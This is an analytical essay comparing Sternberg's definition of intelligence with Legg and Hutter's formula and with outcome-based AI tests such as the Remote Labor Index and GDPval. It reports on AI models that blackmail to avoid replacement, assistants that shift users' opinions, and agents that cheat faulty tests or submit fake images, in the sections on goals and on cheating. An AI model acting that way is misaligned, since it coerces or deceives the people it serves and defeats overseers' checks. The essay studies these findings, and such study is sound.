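In 2007, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter included Sternberg's definition in their collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence. They used the wording of a 2003 interview, in which Sternberg described intelligence as "skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain in your life" within one's sociocultural context. He said this means good grades for some people and becoming a basketball player, an actress or a musician for others.

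Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, picked ten definitions that they thought shared a perspective, including those of Sternberg, Binet and Wechsler. In their reading, all ten involve an individual who interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and copes with situations that nobody could fully anticipate. They combined these features into one definition, which says that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program.

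They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities help an agent reach its goals, including capacities that humans may lack, so their definition does not list any abilities. They mention Sternberg's analytical, creative and practical intelligence only in passing, and say that even he considers the model outdated. That claim is misleading, since he kept all three when he renamed the theory.

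### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
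- Σ means the sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because, like IQ tests, it rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to continue with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

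Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, an example from Legg and Hutter, an agent earns a reward whenever it chooses a different action from last time. The second is a board game. The figures below are invented, and real descriptions would be much longer.

| | Alternating game | Board game | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 bits | 5 bits | |
| Weight | 1/8 | 1/32 | |
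| Board-game specialist's reward | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.025 + 0.031 = 0.056 |
| General learner's reward | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.100 + 0.009 = 0.109 |

The formula gives the general learner almost twice the specialist's score, although a plain average of the rewards would put the specialist ahead, 0.60 to 0.55. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a simple program that records which actions have led to rewards.

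The complexity of an environment depends partly on the programming language used to describe it. If another language needed 5 bits for the alternating game and 3 for the board game, the specialist would win 0.131 to 0.063. Legg and Hutter expected such differences to be small for any reasonable language. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter concluded that the scores are relative to the choice of language. Psychologists face a similar problem when they decide how many vocabulary questions and how many shape puzzles to put in an IQ test.

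Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and leave a practical test for later work. Such a test would use a sample of environments and a computable measure of complexity.

### Intelligence without luck

Legg and Hutter also separate intelligence from success in any single case. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. By the thirteenth round, any intelligent player says yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

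Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the player knew. The formula adds up results over many environments, so one unlucky game has little effect on the total. The same method would help compare Ruth and Dana, the equally able lawyers whose debts and families differed, but they can't both live through the same thousand careers. Researchers can make this comparison with two programs by giving them the same thousand tasks and restarting them each time.

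The researcher still has to decide when to judge the result. In another of their examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. A second explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 per round, and then earns 1.0. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, and the second overtakes it after round 640. Ruth at 34 was in the second agent's position. Legg and Hutter solve this by letting each environment limit its own total reward, so that the environment determines how much reward an agent loses by delaying.

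### What the formula leaves out

Sternberg's definition has several requirements that Legg and Hutter dropped.

| | Sternberg | Legg and Hutter |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | The individual chooses them | The environment sets them through rewards |
| Context | One's own society and culture | Every environment a computer could simulate |
| Weaknesses | A person corrects or compensates for them | They matter only if they reduce the reward |
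| A bad environment | A person can adapt, shape it or leave | The agent can change only what the environment allows |

Legg and Hutter's framework leaves out the individual's choice of goals. This makes agents comparable, since they all face the same tasks, but an agent can never evaluate whether the reward is worth having. The framework therefore excludes the part of Sternberg's theory in which Ruth realizes that she has been pursuing her father's goals.

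Sternberg has written several articles about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. In them, he discusses its effects on people and does not work through how his definition would apply to a machine. Most conclusions about what the definition implies for AI are therefore inferences.

### Whose goals would count?

Suppose Ruth's legal aid organization uses an AI agent, a program that can carry out a long task on its own, to draft appeals in eviction cases. Ruth wants tenants to keep their homes. The company that built the agent wants to gain subscribers and avoid scandals. The agent may also have its own goals, in the limited sense that it tends to work toward certain results whatever its instructions are.

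Sternberg (2026) writes in *Does AI increase cognitive abilities* that AI is "only fulfilling the mission of its programmers", which would mean judging its success by the developer's goals. By that standard, an agent that flattered Ruth into renewing her subscription would be successful even if she lost her cases.

Evidence in the same article suggests that AI systems can also pursue goals their programmers did not give them. Sternberg describes experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which language models faced a simulated threat of being replaced. Five leading models of 2025 resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of trials, though no developer had given them that mission. The scenarios were staged and the models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence of how today's systems behave. And Sternberg asks people to have a coherent story of what they want from life, which is much more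 than a tendency to avoid replacement.

Judging an agent by its own goals would also bring back the problem of easy goals. For example, a thermostat whose only "goal" is to keep a room at 20 degrees nearly always succeeds.

Ruth's goals are the natural choice for anyone deciding whether to buy the agent. The definition would then measure how useful the agent is to her, and the individual in "as the individual defines it" would be Ruth, even though the agent is the one being judged. But an assistant could seem successful by this standard partly because it had changed what its user wanted. Sternberg reports an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which people discussed social issues with the help of a biased AI assistant. Their opinions moved toward the assistant's without their noticing, and warning them about the bias did not reduce the effect.

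The best solution is probably to ask how many different goals an agent could achieve if it were given them. This solves the thermostat problem, as it did for the mathematician who only wanted to keep bees. But this is Legg and Hutter's definition, and it leaves out the individual's own idea of success.

### An agent's context and environment

People usually live in one or two societies, but copies of the same AI model can work in thousands of offices and schools at once. Barack and Jaegle would say that the model has no single level of intelligence. They object to AI researchers' assumptions that intelligence belongs to an individual agent, applies to any context, and fits on a single scale, and they cite universal intelligence as an example of this view.

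Their view is plausible for practical ability. An agent that drafts good appeals in Ruth's office relies on her templates, her knowledge of the local judges and her corrections, and it might do badly elsewhere. But if one model did better than another in nearly every office, it would be natural to call the first more capable in general. Legg and Hutter count culture as part of the environment, which works as long as the test environments include real clients and judges, or good imitations of them.

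Sternberg's requirement that an intelligent agent compensate for its weaknesses applies quite well to machines. An agent can compensate for poor arithmetic by using a calculator, and for an unreliable memory by looking up a ruling, but it has to detect when it is likely to be wrong. One of the faults Sternberg lists in generative AI is that it sometimes makes things up without any indication. By his definition, an agent that invented a precedent in a legal brief would show a serious lack of intelligence even if the rest of the brief were excellent.

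Agents can also adapt to their environment and shape it. The one in Ruth's office could adjust its style after she corrects it, or write a small program that checks every citation. It has much less freedom to select another environment, because an agent normally cannot leave its job. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, which is a small step toward that freedom.

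The people who run the agent impose this restriction, with good reason, so it does not show that the agent lacks ability. Blackmailing an engineer to avoid being replaced is an attempt to shape one's environment, and Sternberg's theory would count it toward practical ability unless wisdom is also required. Refusing to put up with a bad situation is often admirable in a person, but developers who used the definition as a target for AI would reward independence that most of them are trying to limit.

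The final part of the definition concerns analytical, creative and practical abilities. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) matches each of them to a feature of artificial agents. Practical intelligence corresponds to behavior that suits the agent's context, creative intelligence to coming up with new ideas, and analytical intelligence mainly to reasoning and achieving goals. The comparison shows that the categories make sense for machines, but not that the three abilities are distinct in machines. The evidence that they are distinct in people is mixed.

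### Defining AI by its abilities

Other researchers define artificial intelligence by how a system learns or by what it can do, without mentioning success in life. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, allowing for its prior knowledge and experience and the difficulty of the tasks. By this definition, if two programs play a new game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million, the first is more intelligent.

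This is close to the reasoning behind dynamic testing, which Sternberg and his colleagues used in Tanzania. Legg and Hutter also preferred tests in which the subject learns from feedback, and cited a book on the method by Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko. They noted that such tests are expensive to give to people because a trained examiner has to act as the teacher, but that a computer could do this for machines.

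In *Defining Intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai define intelligence, in people and machines, as the maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal. In their view, a system that does well on problems like those in its training data shows achievement or expertise rather than intelligence. Sternberg, by contrast, sees no clear-cut difference between intelligence and achievement or expertise in people.

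Legg and Hutter point out that IQ testing relies on the assumption that the test taker is not just a collection of programs for answering IQ questions. This assumption is safe for humans, but a computer could combine separate programs for number series, shape patterns and analogies, get a respectable IQ score, and be nearly useless for anything else.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues stayed closest to the IQ tradition in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to divide these abilities into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics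 but zero for storing new long-term memories.

Such a profile identifies which abilities are missing, which a single measure of success would not. The total is harder to interpret. Psychologists can summarize a person's abilities in one number because those abilities correlate across people, so somebody who is excellent at mathematics can probably form memories. Abilities may not correlate in the same way across machines.

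Sternberg would also object that the ten areas omit much of what people need in life. A system could score 100 percent and still fail to notice that Ruth's client is too frightened to testify. But one advantage of the ability-based approach over his definition is that nobody has to decide whose goals count.

### Skills that people stop using

Sternberg himself is concerned that people will lose abilities they leave to machines. In *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence*, Sternberg (2024) applies "use it or lose it" to writing and creative thinking. He compares them to long division, which his children already find difficult because they use calculators. He thinks people may not notice the loss and may come to accept mediocre work as creative.

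Some of the best evidence Sternberg cites comes from a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which Preiss and Sternberg (2025) describe in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*. About 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics, some with one of two AI tutors. Practice scores rose by 48 percent with an ordinary chatbot and by 127 percent with a version designed to support learning. After the researchers took the tutors away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17 percent worse than students who had practiced without an AI tutor. The version designed to support learning largely avoided this harm.

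The experiment shows that students can perform better while learning less, but not that people lose skills they already have, which is Sternberg's stronger claim. The result for the second tutor also suggests that the tool's design matters a great deal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 936 Chinese undergraduates in *Generative AI as an External Cognitive Tool* and found similarly mixed results. Heavier AI users tended to rate their academic creativity higher, but they also tended to depend more on AI, and dependence was associated with lower ratings. These tendencies nearly canceled out, leaving a net association of about 0.04 between AI use and creativity ratings. The survey measured everything at one time, so low confidence in one's creativity may lead to dependence as well as result from it.

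### Giftedness that belongs to the tool

In 2026 Sternberg asked what it now means to call somebody gifted. With AI, more people can produce work that looks gifted, but he thinks the gift often belongs to the tool. He compares such people to the man in philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", who follows a rule book to write sensible replies in Chinese without understanding a word. Sternberg adds that someone who spends long enough in the room may forget about the rule book and take credit for the replies.

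Under Sternberg's earlier theory, Ruth was compensating for a weakness when she let a more fluent colleague argue her cases, even though the colleague was doing difficult intellectual work. It is not obvious why getting an AI to write the argument should be different, so doing that is harder to condemn than Sternberg suggests.

Sternberg answers that generative AI does higher-level thinking, whereas pens and calculators only support it. This distinguishes AI from a pen but not from Ruth's colleague, who also does higher-level thinking. A better answer is that Ruth knew exactly what her colleague contributed and could judge whether it was good. Someone who can no longer tell a strong argument from a weak one has not compensated for a weakness, because they cannot tell when the help is poor. Sternberg comes close to this view at the end of his article, where he expects the gifted people of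 the future to be those who best understand their changing strengths and weaknesses.

Sternberg also points out that people cannot always consult AI. They need some of their intelligence immediately, for example when a date asks an embarrassing question or an audience challenges a speaker. On a classroom test, they may have a few minutes to answer a question but no access to AI, or no time to check its answer. AI can help most with work that takes longer. These limits depend largely on manners and rules, so they could change. For example, Sternberg's main objection to a speaker receiving answers through an earphone is that somebody might notice.

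### What Sternberg says AI cannot do

In 2024 Sternberg called generative AI "replicative". He thought it could recombine existing ideas but was unlikely to produce ideas that defy a paradigm, which would come from humans "at least for a long time". In 2026 he added that it may be highly accurate on elementary information but not on advanced information.

AI has already produced correct and original results in advanced mathematics, which counts against both claims. In Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve, language models write computer programs, and automatic tests select the best ones for further improvement. Novikov and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system had found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the earlier method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

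Sternberg could reply that a faster method is not a new paradigm, and that humans had posed the problem. Preiss and Sternberg call problem finding "still a human attribute". This claim is easier to defend, because improving on a known method does not require working out which questions are worth asking. But Sternberg has not said what an AI would have to produce to count as defying a paradigm, so a skeptic could raise the standard after each success.

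Preiss and Sternberg also argue that AI is better at generating ideas than at evaluating them, citing 1998 work by the philosopher Margaret Boden. In mathematics, software can now check a formal proof line by line, so AI systems can use it to test their ideas. The argument is still reasonable for the arts and politics, where people disagree about what is good and nobody has such a checker for a novel or a housing policy. An experiment by Doshi and Hauser gives some support to Sternberg's worry about sameness. Stories written with AI help were rated more creative than stories people wrote alone, but they also resembled one another more.

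Sternberg's claims about wisdom are only partly predictions. He writes that humans will have to supply the wisdom to decide what a better world looks like and the practical intelligence to create it. He could turn out to be wrong about practical intelligence as AI agents take on more complicated work, but his point about wisdom is mostly about who ought to decide. An AI might give Ruth excellent advice on whether to leave her job, and might even correctly predict which choice she would regret. If individuals define success for themselves, she would still have to decide what she wanted from her work.

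## What do real-world results show about AI agents?

Developers have mostly tested AI systems the way schools test students, with questions that have a known answer and include all the information needed to find it. An outcome-based test instead scores a system on the result of real or realistic work. To test an AI agent's legal skill, a developer could give it a bar exam, or have it draft one of Ruth's appeals and ask experienced lawyers to compare the draft with hers.

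The appeal of outcome-based tests is close to Sternberg's view that intelligence shows in what people accomplish, except that the client sets the goal. But two prominent examples, the Remote Labor Index and GDPval, do not cite Sternberg. They were designed to measure how much paid work AI could do.

### Real freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork who had already done the work for clients. The projects include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The test has four steps:

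1. A freelancer supplies the client's brief, the input files and the finished work, and reports how long it took and what it cost.
2. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files and does the project without help from a person.
3. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it.
4. The majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

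The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5 percent of the projects. Evaluators judged almost half of all the agents' work poor in quality and more than a third of it incomplete. Failures included a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos and written reports.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly all the work fails. Two people who each accepted a random 3 percent of the work would agree in about 94 percent of cases. The low scores are still believable, because many of the failures were obvious.

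Agents have improved quickly since then. In July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) reported a rate of 16.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *AI打工大排行* (2026). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, but Fable 5.2 still falls short of the freelancer on most projects.

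Even within this one test, the agents' ranking depends on the measure. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what clients would have paid for the projects each agent completed, out of a possible $143,991.

| Agent, October 2025 | Projects completed | Value of those projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | $1,180 |

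Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but GPT-5 would have earned more. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper work. With so few successes, one expensive project could change the ranking.

### Why 41 percent and 79 percent are not comparable

Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The test, from a foundation started by François Chollet, consists of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve all the games when the test appeared, while the leading models scored under 1 percent.

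Fable 5.2's scores on the Remote Labor Index and ARC are not directly comparable, so they don't show that it is almost twice as good at puzzles as at work. Its 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index is a share of projects, while its ARC score also depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. The human standards also differ, because an agent on the Remote Labor Index has to match a specialist who does such work for a living, while the ARC games require no specialist knowledge.

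The size of the task also affects the percentage. Suppose a project has ten parts, a client will reject it if any part is bad, and an agent gets each part right 92 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the client will accept about 43 percent (0.92¹⁰) of the agent's projects. The same agent would score 92 percent on a test that graded the parts separately.

If a model scores 79 percent on one test and 41 percent on another, we can't tell whether it is better at reasoning than at practical work. It makes more sense to compare two models on the same test, or to follow results on one test over time.

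### Tasks from forty-four occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of professions. Experienced professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. On a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a professional's work with an AI system's without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By December 2025, Arora (2025) had reported in *GDPVAL* that the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 70.9 percent.

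In 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent on GDPval but completed only 1.7 percent of the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval's tasks are usually shorter, with a median of about four or five hours, and many of them end in a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index has more design, video and 3D modeling, which these models did badly. Both tests cover paid work, but the GDPval result suggests that GPT-5 was approaching professional standards, while the Remote Labor Index result suggests that it was nearly useless as a freelancer.

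Sternberg objects that somebody else has already formulated the problems students get in school, and the same is true of much of GDPval. It leaves out tasks that require "extensive tacit knowledge" or communication between people, and it includes the full context in each request. When the requests were cut to an average of 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

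The choice of occupations matters too. Kan, Megalaa and Patel argue in *GDPx* (2026) that a test of leading models should cover the fields where AI will be most valuable, such as chip design and cybersecurity, rather than those that make up a large share of the economy. They left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12 percent when they released the test in early November 2026. Later that month, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering.

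An employer may not care about any of these averages. The research organization Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

If the GDPval test measures what businesses need, businesses should use models more as the models' scores improve. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared GDPval gains with growth in the use of its leading models across 19 kinds of business department. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12 percent of the differences in that growth between departments. With only 19 departments, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. This is weak evidence that the test captures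 what businesses value, and price and habit also affect which models people use.

### Can an agent run a shop?

Running a shop is a useful test because profit provides a score. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each step is simple, but the agents often did worse as the simulation went on. An exam that tested each step separately would have missed this weakness.

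In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop for real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and customers talked it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. In a second phase, newer models with better tools and stricter procedures mostly made a profit, but employees could still persuade them to consider foolish deals.

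More computing does not always help. According to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort rather than at the maximum setting.

*AutoVend* (2026) describes a harder simulation with 20 vending machines in places such as factories and campuses. The machines share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of five AI agents did worse than a program that managed the stock by fixed rules. One such rule might be to reorder whenever fewer than ten cans remain.

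The comparison is useful to vending machine owners, because the simpler program is probably also cheaper. It is a poor comparison of intelligence, since the program can only manage stock.

### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, participants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, such as an election result. Their forecasts are scored against what happens, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before. AFP reported the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

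A different comparison by Metaculus ended in a statistical tie. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic scale, on which a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a 61 percent chance and giving it 50 percent, while a 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1 and 50 percent. AI has therefore caught up with professionals on these questions, but whether it has overtaken people depends on if we judge by the contest or the team comparison. The contest winner also had to beat a large field over a limited number of questions, so luck can decide the top places.

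These contests are among the best available outcome measures because participants cannot raise their scores by impressing a judge. But they cover only questions that someone else has chosen and that have a clear answer within a few months.

### More code, but how much more software?

Studies of programmers show most clearly that how much AI appears to help depends on which outcome is measured. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

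If both increases applied to the same programmers, each release would now involve about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of the extra code may improve existing software without leading to a new release. Writing code is also only one step in producing software, and people still have to decide what to build, review the code and find users.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026) reported a more favorable result. It followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and developers did not later undo a larger share of them, which is some evidence that quality held up. However, developers can also meet such a target by splitting their work into smaller changes, so the count may overstate the gain.

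AI appears to have transformed the work when measured by coding activity, but to have improved it moderately when measured by releases. Neither conclusion is wrong, but releases and downloads are closer to what the software is for.

### Who gets the credit?

If Ruth corrects an agent's draft and then wins the appeal, the win does not show how much the agent contributed. The same problem arises without human help. Xinzhiyuan reports that in the mid-2026 round of the Remote Labor Index, a second agent played a demanding client, checked the work and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. Its 16.1 percent rate is therefore a result for the model, the second agent and the budget combined.

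By Sternberg's standard, using a critic is a sensible way to compensate for a weakness. A buyer would also want the agent to have the best available tools. But anyone comparing the models' capabilities has to give them all the same tools and money.

Human help can account for most of the time a task takes. On average, GDPval's tasks took a professional 404 minutes, and GPT-5 finished them about 90 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated what would happen if an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each result and did the task again whenever GPT-5's work was not good enough. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent, the average time is

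4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

where 4.5 minutes is GPT-5's own working time. The expert would finish only 1.12 times faster than without AI. A better model would save more, since the expert would have to redo fewer tasks.

### When a client's approval is not enough

The Remote Labor Index uses evaluators' acceptance as a proxy for the value of the work. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each decision, which is long enough to see that a floor plan does not match the client's sketch, but perhaps not to discover that the building would be uncomfortable to live in. A client may also accept a logo that attracts no customers.

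Mazeika and colleagues had to exclude work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also left out work that involves dealing with people, such as tutoring and project management. An agent could therefore score 100 percent and still be poor at much of what Sternberg calls practical intelligence. Longer tests would help, but an agent would be obsolete by the time researchers had followed its project for two years.

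Approval can also depend on presentation. In GDPval, instructing GPT-5 to check its work and formatting carefully, along with some changes to its tools, raised its win rate by about five percentage points. Good formatting has some value to a client, but it does not mean the model understands accounting better.

A success rate also counts all failures equally. When experts looked again at tasks where GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated about 3 percent of its failures as catastrophic, for example because the work contained a dangerous mistake. Since GPT-5 lost on 61 percent of tasks, this would mean about 18 catastrophes in every 1,000 tasks. In some jobs, a single catastrophe could cost more than all the successes saved.

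### Success by cheating

An agent can also get a good result by exploiting a flaw in how people measure it, which AI researchers call reward hacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass this test only by writing code to produce the test's expected answer, which the instructions forbade.

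When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading a single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 that had not read it.

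Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the test would accept, it reported the faulty test. A company that ranked models by how many tests their code passed would have ranked it below the models that cheated.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

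Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates do not show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But cheating also occurs on realistic projects, such as those in the Remote Labor Index, where GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model. An evaluator could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself, so a client who looked only at the images might have been satisfied. If intelligence means only getting the result that somebody measures, submitting the fake images would count as intelligent.

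### What exams still do better

Exam-like tests are much cheaper to score when a computer can check the answers. For GDPval, experts made nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so scoring one model took about 2,000 hours of experts' time. AI judges are not yet a good substitute for experts. On the Remote Labor Index, they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold.

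Exams are also better at showing why a system fails. An animation might be rejected because of poor planning, weak vision or a corrupt file. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to the agents' inability to check their own work, especially images and sound, but had to infer this from evaluators' comments. With short problems, a researcher can change one thing at a time. Vaid could show that acceptance encouraged cheating because the experiments used the same cheat and changed only its label.

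Chollet's objection that training can produce skill without intelligence also applies less to unfamiliar puzzles than to real-world projects. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that developers cannot train models on them, but a model asked to design a logo may still have been trained on millions of similar ones.

Exam scores still depend on the tools a system has. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that the model's score on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, was nearly perfect with a custom set-up. OpenAI put that score at 99.9 percent, according to The Next Web (2026). The two scores differ by 37 points for the same model on the same puzzles, so ARC scores are comparable only if the set-ups match.
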